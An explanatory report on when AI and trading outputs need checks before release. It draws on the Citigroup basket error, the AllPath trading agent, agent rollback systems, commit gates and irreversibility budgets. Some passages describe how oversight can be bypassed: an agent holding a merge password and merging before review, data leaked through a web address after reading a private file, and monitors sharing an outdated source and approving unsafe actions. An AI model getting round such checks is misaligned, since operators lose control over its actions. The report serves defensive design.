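|---|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | Before | 349 | $444 billion |
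| Hard blocks stopped part of it | Before | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected a few orders | Before | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading algorithm received the rest | Release | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during trading | After | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled | After | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time of the cancellation, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million, and one index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion because it was spreading the sales over the whole day. A faster strategy could have done far more damage in the same time.

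The main failure was in the checks before release. The software had a $2 billion hard block on individual orders but none on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used a basket-level block since 2013.

The soft blocks produced warnings, but the software put 711 messages in one window and showed only the first 18. The trader could override all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling, and did so. The warning about the basket's total value gave no figure because the price data were missing. A final confirmation box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

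As the released orders entered the execution system, it generated 284 alerts about their size in six seconds, but staff were slow to respond. The team that normally watched these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it usually monitored clients' orders. When the market fell, the covering desk phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why, without realising that Citigroup was the seller.

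A second monitoring team missed most of the problem because its software hid 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31. By then the trader had noticed an unexpected position at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30.

At the average rate of about $100 million a minute, sales in those last three and a half minutes alone would total roughly $350 million. A five-second alert is therefore of limited use unless the person who receives it can recognise the problem and has a cancel button that works the first time.

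Citigroup later added a hard block on baskets above $4 billion and lowered the limit for each order to $250 million. The basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but on its own it would still allow a basket almost 70 times as large as the trader intended.

### When an exchange undoes a trade

A firm can ask the exchange to cancel a completed trade. Exchanges do this only if the price was clearly wrong, because the other party relied on the trade. Someone who sold shares to Knight may already have spent the money on other shares, and a cancellation would leave them with a position they hadn't planned for.

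US stock exchanges generally give a firm 30 minutes after a trade to request a review. In 2012, they could cancel a trade if its price differed from a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the error, by at least:

- 10% for shares priced up to $25
- 5% for shares priced between $25 and $50
- 3% for shares priced above $50
- 30% for any share, if the error affected 20 or more stocks

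Knight's error affected 154 stocks, so the 30% threshold applied. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of them. The SEC found that prices had moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks, so trades in most of those stocks stood.

US markets have since introduced price bands, which follow a share's recent average price and block most trades outside that range. For a large company's share at $170, the band is usually 5% in each direction, or about $161.50 to $178.50. Exchanges now rarely cancel trades made inside the bands during normal hours.

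Some exchanges can also change the price of a trade. CME Group, which runs large US futures exchanges, generally allows eight minutes to request a review and can move an erroneous price back to the edge of an acceptable range. The firm then loses less money but keeps the position it didn't want.

None of this helps when the price is normal and the reason for the trade is wrong. Suppose the agent from the earlier example buys 500 shares of the wrong company at $171. The exchange has no grounds to cancel, so the firm must sell the shares again. If they trade like the Goldman Sachs shares discussed earlier, buying and then selling costs the spread of 5.8 cents a share, or $29. The price may also have moved in either direction:

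| Time until the firm finds the mistake | Typical price move per share | On 500 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4 cents | $20 |
| 20 minutes | 43 cents | $217 |
| One trading day | $1.92 | $960 |

A check that finishes ten seconds after the trade is therefore still useful to this firm. Reversing the trade then costs little, as long as the order was too small to move the market.

### A trading agent that rewrites its own rules

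The failures at Knight and Citigroup involved ordinary software. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent built on language models that has run since August 2026. It trades US shares and options in a paper-trading account, which uses live market prices but no real money.

AllPath makes most live decisions without the language model. Each strategy is a file containing a written argument for an investment and a set of rules, such as "sell everything if the price falls below $170". During market hours, ordinary code tests the rules every 15 to 60 minutes. When a rule is triggered, further code checks the resulting order against limits on order value and trades per day. Depending on the strategy, the order then goes to the broker or waits for the operator's approval.

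The language model reviews the day's trading every night and can propose changes to the strategies. Before a change takes effect, code checks three things:

- The strategy file hasn't changed since the model wrote the proposal.
- The version number has increased.
- The proposal alters only the argument and the rules. It can't give the strategy permission to trade without approval, for example.

These checks keep the files consistent, but they don't test whether a new rule is a good idea.

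#### With and without human approval

For the first two and a half weeks, every change from the nightly review needed the operator's approval. The model proposed six changes, and the operator approved four and rejected two. The median decision took 8.8 hours. The fastest took 11 minutes and the slowest, over a weekend, took 80.7 hours.

One approved change fixed an error in a strategy for Nvidia shares. The strategy's rules limited the position to "less than 12", meaning 12%, but the software measured positions as decimals (20% was 0.2), so the limit could never take effect. The rule had passed the code's checks because its syntax was valid, and the model detected the mistake when it reviewed the strategy.

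Both rejected proposals were to buy chip shares after their prices had risen. They passed every code check, but the operator believed the industry was cyclical and preferred to wait for lower prices.

For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect automatically, within about two minutes, if they passed the code checks. All 56 changes passed. Of these, 24 were for a second account that copies the operator's real holdings and never sends orders, so only the other 32 could affect the simulated trades.

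The 56 changes added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, a median of eight days after the model added them. At the shortest interval, the code could test a rule about 100 times in eight days. A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, since the operator might have been reorganising the strategy. The 11 removals also weren't all separate judgments, because the model had added one rule to four strategies on the same night and the operator removed it from all four on the same day.

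After the approval step was dropped, the human operator still reviewed the rules, but usually once they had been active for about a week.

Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* summarises the EU regulator's advice that firms using AI should watch for small changes that add up to a large, untested one. AllPath's code wouldn't detect this because it compares each proposal with the current file. A periodic review that compares the current strategy with the last version a person approved could catch it.

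#### Orders that never existed

In another incident, AllPath tried to trade options while the market was closed. The broker's system returned a success message without an order number. AllPath recorded the orders as "submitted", although the broker had never placed them.

This also used up five rules that were designed to act only once, so they couldn't create real orders until the operator reset them. Meanwhile, AllPath's records showed orders that didn't exist. No automated check caught this, and the operator found it by reading the log. AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error. Regularly comparing the log with the broker's list of orders, as the EU rules require of firms, should also have revealed the problem.

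The operator discovered a similar problem with four strategies that had stayed marked as drafts for several days. The code skipped drafts, so it wasn't monitoring their stop-losses, the rules for selling a share if its price falls too far. Every page displayed the strategies as normal. A check on individual orders couldn't have helped, because the code wouldn't have sent any for these strategies.

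#### What the comparison can support

Zhang, the paper's first author, is the system's only operator and explained the two rejections from memory. With no real money at risk, Zhang may have been more relaxed or less careful than a professional trader. The two periods came one after the other in different market conditions, and the first contained only six decisions. The paper reports no investment returns, so it can't show whether human approval made the strategies more profitable. It does show that code and a person caught different kinds of problems in this system.

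### Which trading decisions can wait

A delay of 8.8 hours is often harmless for a change in strategy. Normal trading in US shares ends at 4 p.m. and resumes at 9:30 the next morning, 17.5 hours later. If the model proposes a change in the evening and the operator approves it 8.8 hours later, the new rules can be ready before the market opens. Research can also wait if the check finishes before anyone trades on the results.

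The same delay would ruin many live orders. Some of AllPath's orders waited between 20 minutes and two hours for approval, and the agent noted the effect in its records. One rule was to sell Micron shares above $1,050, but they sold at $1,038. Another was to buy below $1,030, but the purchase went through at $1,034. Only 12 share orders went through the approval queue and the operator rejected one, which is too few to tell whether the rejection was worth the delays.

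The fund in the earlier example hopes to gain $1.70 a share by tomorrow. During a two-hour wait, the price typically moves $1.07, almost two thirds of that gain. A fund that plans to hold the shares for a year and hopes for a much larger gain could accept this, so even some orders can wait for a person to review them.

Decisions that reduce risk are different, because waiting leaves the risk in place. After the model found that the Nvidia limit didn't work, there was no working limit while the fix awaited approval. A firm could stop new purchases under a faulty strategy immediately and spend longer reviewing the permanent fix. AllPath has a similar exception for options. Its limits on order value never prevent it from closing a position, since this could trap the operator in a losing trade.

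Corrections can also cause harm. Knight's technicians spread the fault to seven more servers when they tried to repair it. Firms therefore need to prepare and test their emergency actions in advance. Under the European Commission's regulation, they must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and must test their shutdown plans every year.

Slow human review can protect fast orders if people use it to set the limits the software applies. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended an order when the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile. Nobody reviewed it again until after the mistaken basket more than two years later. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the basket's orders. The FCA found that, at the old threshold, it would have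 suspended more of them and reduced the amount sold.

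## Deciding which applications suit delayed checks

A fund that trades once a day can easily afford a two-second check, while a market maker can't, and applications outside trading differ just as much. To decide whether an application can release its outputs before the verdict, a developer can ask four questions:

- How soon does someone use the output?
- Can anyone undo its effects?
- How bad is an error that gets through?
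- What does a second of waiting cost?

### A rule for when to gate

Gating prevents harm only if the output is bad, the check catches it, and someone would otherwise have used it before the verdict. Even then, the application might have been able to undo part of the harm afterwards. Gating is therefore worthwhile when

p × s × q × (1 − r) × H > cost of waiting

where:

- p is the chance that the output is bad
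- s is the share of bad outputs that the check catches
- q is the chance that someone uses the output before the verdict
- r is the share of the harm that the application can undo
- H is the harm, in money, if nobody corrects a bad output

Errors that the check misses don't count, because they reach the user under either arrangement.

The table applies the rule to three cases. All figures are illustrative, including the waiting cost of one cent per second, or $36 an hour.

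| | Money transfer | Casual chat reply | Code change awaiting review |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a bad output | 0.5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| s, share caught | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| q, chance of use before the verdict | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| r, share of harm undone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| H, harm | $2,000 | $1 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm that gating prevents | $7.20 | $0.0002 | $0.05 |
| Length of the check | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 10 minutes |
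| Cost of waiting | $0.02 | $0.02 | $6 |
| Better arrangement | Gate | Release first | Release to the reviewer |

The transfer would justify a wait of up to 12 minutes, long enough for a person to look at it. r is low because, as *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out, software that triggers a mistaken payment can't simply reverse it and can only attempt a compensating action, such as a refund.

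The chat reply justifies a wait of only 20 milliseconds. By this arithmetic even SentGuard's 36-millisecond check is too slow, but users don't notice delays that short, so they do almost no harm. A chat application could hold each reply until it passes a fast check, then run the two-second check after releasing it.

A reviewer reads the code change first, and very little can go wrong at that stage, so there is no reason to hold it back while the tests run. Merging it into the shared code is riskier because other people start to rely on it immediately. With q at 100%, making the merge wait for the tests prevents $5 of expected harm. If the reviewer takes ten minutes to read the change, the tests will have finished and the wait costs nothing. Even if the reviewer finishes in four minutes and sits idle for the other six, the wait costs only $3.60.

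### Where the rule can mislead

The rule is least reliable for rare disasters, because nobody knows p. Suppose a chat reply could lead to $1 million of irreversible harm. With the other chat figures unchanged, gating is worth $4 per reply if this happens once in 100,000 replies, far more than the two-cent cost of waiting, but only $0.004 if it happens once in 100 million. A developer who tested 10,000 replies and found no disasters could conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, and both of these rates are below that. For harms this serious, it is safer to gate even without a good estimate of p.

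Estimates can also fail when conditions change. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a system to keep unsafe actions below 5% of tasks. Unsafe actions occurred in 1.9% of new tasks with familiar kinds of fault, but in 16% to 26% of tasks with new kinds.

Developers may also overestimate s, especially if they assume that two checks give twice the protection. In the same study, using a different data source for the second check helped much more than using a different model. When two different models checked an agent's proposals against the same, sometimes outdated, source, both approved 62.9% of the unsafe proposals. When the second model used an independent source, the figure fell to 22.9%.

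A p measured on ordinary users doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time. The attacker can also copy text as it appears, which makes q 100% and r zero. They can also look for the kinds of output that the check misses.

Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a similar formula, multiplying probability, severity and the number of people or systems affected. But it keeps different kinds of harm separate instead of adding them up, and distinguishes reversible harm from irreversible harm. It concludes that reviewing and undoing actions can't replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. A hospital might likewise decide never to release a patient's identity without checking first, whatever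 the formula gives.

#### The cost of false blocks

The rule also leaves out false blocks. If a check wrongly stops a share f of good outputs and each false block costs B, gating adds a cost of (1 − p) × f × B. For the transfer, a 1% false-block rate and a cost of $5 each would add about five cents, too little to change the decision. Release-first checks may also wrongly retract good answers, so strictly only the difference between the costs of these two errors matters.

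For some agents, wrongly blocked actions matter more than the delay. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that blocks any action whose effects it can't find a good enough way to undo, and scored six models from 0 to 1 on how well they completed customer-service tasks. On airline tasks, the gate raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 and lowered those of the two stronger ones. On retail tasks, the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The weaker models may have made more mistakes for the gate to stop, but the researchers didn't establish the cause. The scores also don't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

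### How delays add up for agents

If an agent works for three hours, a one-minute review of the finished work adds only about half a per cent to the total time. But the agent may take hundreds of actions, and it usually needs the result of one before it can choose the next. If it takes 500 actions and waits two seconds for a check on each, the checks add 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

Measured check times vary widely. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a small guard model took 26.8 milliseconds per action, which would add up to 13 seconds over 500 actions. The agent took 2.86 seconds per action, so a user would hardly notice the check. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per action, or five minutes over 500 actions. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a guard model sent its objections to the agent, which revised its plan.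 This raised the average step time from 1.88 seconds to 6.98, so 500 steps would take 58 minutes instead of 16.

False blocks accumulate too. At the 0.4% false-block rate of Claude Code's automated check, a task of 500 actions would have about two. If every false block ended the task, and blocks were independent, about 86% of such tasks would fail. Anthropic avoids this by returning the refusal to the agent with a reason, so the agent can look for a safer way to continue. A false block then usually requires only one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

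### Undoing an agent's mistakes

Much of the recent work on delayed checks for agents follows the "post-facto validation" that Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *GoEX*. Reading a model's code before it runs is difficult, so they suggested letting people judge the result instead. They compared this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but acknowledged that the process may matter more for some work, such as an audit report.

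Judging results afterwards is safe only if bad results do limited damage. Their software, GoEx, therefore combines two protections, undo and damage confinement.

GoEx can undo an action in two ways. It can ask the language model to write a reverse action, such as deleting the row that the original action added, and test both actions on a small copy to see whether they cancel out. Or it can keep the old version. For files, it uses Git, which records every saved version. For databases, it leaves the changes uncommitted until the user accepts them. The second method is more dependable but slower. For databases, it is also close to gating, because other users normally don't see uncommitted changes.

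Damage confinement is for actions that no one can reverse. An assistant might be allowed to read email but not send it, or to order a pizza but not use the bank account. In the rule, undo raises r and damage confinement lowers H.

Later systems show that undo can help an agent do its job. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved an agent's files and conversation history before each decision. When the agent got stuck, it could return to an earlier point with a note about what had gone wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the system restored the conversation but not the files, the agent succeeded on only 43.9% of tasks.

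Zhuang and colleagues also had a safety model review every action before it ran. GPT-5.4 did markedly worse with this review than without it, while a smaller model did about the same. The experiment measured completed tasks, not harm avoided. It also made errors easy to notice, because after each submission the agent learned the first requirement it had failed, whereas in ordinary work a mistake may go unnoticed for days.

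The same approach works for repairing computer systems. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes STRATUS, whose agents can roll back a failed repair to a safe state. On two benchmarks, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents.

#### What undo can't restore

Actions get harder to undo as time passes. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file and then let a person change it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the person's work. A method that merged the versions kept that work if the two had changed different paragraphs, and otherwise left the conflict unresolved. The value of r therefore depends on when the verdict arrives, since a complete undo might be possible after ten seconds but not after a day.

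Undo is also limited to changes inside the system. AgentRewind can restore the agent's working folder but can't reverse a request the agent has sent to another service. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works provided any kind of rollback. Reversing outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer.

### Gating only what can't be undone

An agent can avoid most of the delay by waiting only before actions that are hard to reverse. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent whose developer labels each type of action in advance as never, always or possibly irreversible. The agent immediately runs actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling a page. A person must approve actions that always are, such as uploading a file. For actions that might be, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask for approval.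 *SPECMEM* (2026) uses a similar division to save time. While a check is still running, the system may carry out a call that only reads data or whose effects it can compensate for, but irreversible calls must wait for the check to finish.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use on a five-level scale. The lowest level includes tools that only read data, and the highest includes tools that send information to outsiders. By default, their gate holds calls to tools in the top three levels, which contain 32% of the tools, for a person to review. When they replayed 1,209 recorded harmless tasks, the gate would have held about 22% of the agent's calls. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions would wait for about 109 checks. If each check took two seconds, the total wait would be under four minutes, compared with about 17 minutes if every action were checked.

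The savings depend on the labels. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI model, agreed with 75 and thought that 67 should be higher. Many of the disagreements were about what counts as undoing an action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) offers a stricter test, under which an action counts as reversible only if undoing it stays within a fixed budget in the worst case. It might be possible to rebuild a deleted database from paper records, but the deletion would fail this test, so the agent would have to ask a person first.

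#### Holding the irreversible step until the end

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car for a holiday, then sends a confirmation email. The Atomix software makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, although the hotel may charge a cancellation fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. Atomix sends the email if all the bookings succeed. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

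In a test, Atomix sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that shouldn't have. The software adds only microseconds to each action. But it doesn't assess whether an email is sensible, so a developer has to attach a separate check that runs after the agent has made the reservations and before the email goes out. The developer also has to label each tool correctly, because Atomix would send an email immediately if the email tool were marked as reversible.

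### Checking at commit points

A commit point is the moment when provisional work takes effect, such as when an agent saves a program, merges a code change or sends a batch of messages. Checking the work at this point takes less time than checking every intermediate step, and the version checked is the one people will use.

AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* recommends delayed checks for coding assistants. At Bedrock's default interval of 50 characters, a function of 5,000 characters needs 100 checks. If 15 developers each generate one, the service runs 1,500 checks, which can exceed the customer's limit and stall everyone's work. AWS suggests checking the user's request, then the finished code before the assistant saves it or adds it to the shared code. Teams that want to check while the model writes can check every 1,000 characters,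 which reduces the 100 checks to five.

People may also pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans submitted for their approval but only 3% of the requests to run individual commands. They may have rejected some plans as a matter of taste, so the difference doesn't prove that they were better at catching dangerous plans than dangerous commands.

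A commit check can fail if something changes between the verdict and the action. Suppose an agent has permission to alter a database, the check confirms this, and a manager withdraws the permission a moment later. Zheng and colleagues deliberately created such situations, and checks that ran before the action couldn't stop the unsafe change. The solution was for the database to test the conditions again in the same indivisible operation that made the change. With all the conditions included, this guard allowed no unsafe actions in 216 trials. A version that didn't test for approval missed the cases where someone had withdrawn it.

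*Guarded Commits* (2026) deals with a related gap in code review. If the agent holds the password needed to merge code, it can merge a change while the reviewer is still reading. A log would show afterwards that nobody had approved the change, but it wouldn't prevent the merge. In the paper's design, only a separate program holds the password, and it merges a change only if it finds an approval for that exact change.

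### When reversible steps combine into irreversible harm

Gating only irreversible actions can miss harm caused by a series of reversible ones. An agent might write a harmful script, which is easy to delete, and then run it. Or it might read a private document and then open a web page whose address contains the document's text. Reading changes nothing and opening a page looks harmless, but together they send the text to whoever runs the site.

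Some actions can also be undone only for a limited time. If an agent deletes a Git branch, the work usually remains recoverable for a while, but it is lost permanently if the agent later purges old data from the repository to remove a leaked password. One task that Zhuang and colleagues used includes this risk, and an agent can complete it only by restoring the deleted work before the purge.

One solution is to judge each action in light of earlier ones. When Claude Code runs a script that it wrote earlier, Anthropic's check evaluates the script's contents as well as the command that starts it. Once an agent has read something, Waghmare and Sufi's gate assigns the highest level to any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. In a test on 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action, the gate would have referred all 29 to a person.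 A simpler gate that referred only actions that change something would have covered 18. The other 11 were covered only because the full gate treats web visits as possible leaks. On harmless tasks, the full gate made only nine more referrals than the simpler one (1,904 compared with 1,895).

*DreamGuard* (2026) describes a model that keeps a running record of the task so that several weak warnings can add up to an alarm. On a test of risks that develop over many steps, the model caught most of the dangerous sequences, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. It takes 0.025 seconds per call, so 500 calls add only about 13 seconds.

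#### A shared budget for irreversible losses

Harm can also build up across agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses a day. When a supplier's prices jumped, many agents placed orders at the same time. Every order was within the $50,000 limit, but the total loss averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate, and 48 times with 1,000 agents.

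The proposed solution resembles a trading firm's limit on total financial exposure. Before each order, trusted software outside the agents' control estimates how much of the money the company might fail to recover and deducts that amount from a shared budget. The simulation used a cautious estimate of 52% of the price, so a $15,000 order used $7,800 of the budget, which would cover 32 such orders. Losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. Splitting a large order into many small ones didn't get around the limit, because the deductions added up to the same amount.

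Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a release-first alternative that stopped all the agents once their observed losses reached the limit. Total losses exceeded the limit by 3% when loss reports arrived immediately, but reached 2.2 times the limit when the reports arrived 50 time steps late.

The budget allowed only 14% of the orders placed during the rush, and some of those it blocked may have been good purchases. The budget also depends on the loss estimates, so if someone labels a nonrefundable purchase as refundable, the company can still lose more than it planned.

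### The rule applied to other applications

The table applies the four questions to coding agents and five other applications. Several have more than one stage, and the right arrangement changes when the output starts to affect anything outside the application.

| Application | When someone uses the output | Can anyone undo it? | Harm from a missed error | Cost of waiting | Suitable arrangement |
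|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent editing project files | When someone runs or merges the code | Usually, through version control | Low until then | High over hundreds of edits | Release edits, gate the merge |
| Coding agent deleting data or publishing | Immediately | Often not | High | Low | Gate |
| Drafted document or email | When the user sends it | Yes, until then | Low before sending, sometimes high after | Low at the moment of sending | Release the draft, gate sending |
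| Clinical note | When staff rely on it | Partly | High | Low before signing | Release the draft to the clinician, gate the record |
| Card payment | Immediately, though goods may ship later | Partly, through a chargeback | Moderate | High at the till | Fast gate, then a slower check before shipping |
| Live captions | Within seconds | The text, but not what people have read | Usually low | High | Release and correct |
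| Robot movement | Immediately | Often not | High | Low before it moves, high during movement | Gate the plan, apply fixed rules during movement |

Sources disagree about whether sending an email can be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the actions an agent may take without approval, as long as the agent notifies the user and offers an undo. Patil et al. and the Atomix researchers treat a sent email as irreversible. An email program can partly resolve this disagreement by waiting a few seconds before sending, which is how "undo send" buttons commonly work. A ten-second delay leaves time for a two-second check while the user carries on with other work.

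Clinical notes need a stricter gate. According to Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, a health-records system requires confirmation before nearly every change, while a personal notepad can accept routine edits without asking. Their guard model handles both with one adjustable threshold. It estimates the probability that it should execute an action, ask a person or refuse. If refusing is the most likely option, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

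execute ÷ (execute + ask)

and proceeds only if the result reaches the threshold. With probabilities of 60% for executing, 30% for asking and 10% for refusing, the result is 0.67. A notepad with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the edit, and a records system with a threshold of 0.9 would ask. An AI-written note can still appear on the clinician's screen immediately, since the clinician has to read it anyway. The check needs to finish before the note enters the record, where a colleague might prescribe from it.

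With card payments, the bank has to approve or decline while the customer waits, so any check before that decision must be fast. A cardholder who later reports fraud may get the money back through a chargeback, which reverses the payment. But this often moves the loss to the shop, which has already handed over the goods, so r may be close to 100% for the cardholder and close to zero for the shop. An online shop that ships the next morning can run a much slower check overnight, but a shop that sells downloads doesn't have that time.

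Live captions suit delayed checks better than most applications do. Holding captions for two seconds would put them about five words further behind the speaker, and a deaf person in a meeting might lose the chance to reply. The software can correct a misheard word on the screen and in the saved transcript. A fast filter for private details such as card numbers is still worth having. A broadcast that already runs several seconds late leaves time for a fuller check before the captions appear.

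How long a safety check takes largely determines when a robot can use it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time different checks added to a harmless task. Fixed rules added almost no time, small guard models added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and systems that reasoned more extensively added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel 7.6 metres during the fastest of these longer checks. It can wait for such a check on its plan while standing still, but once it starts to move, it needs rules that act almost immediately, such as a speed limit near people.
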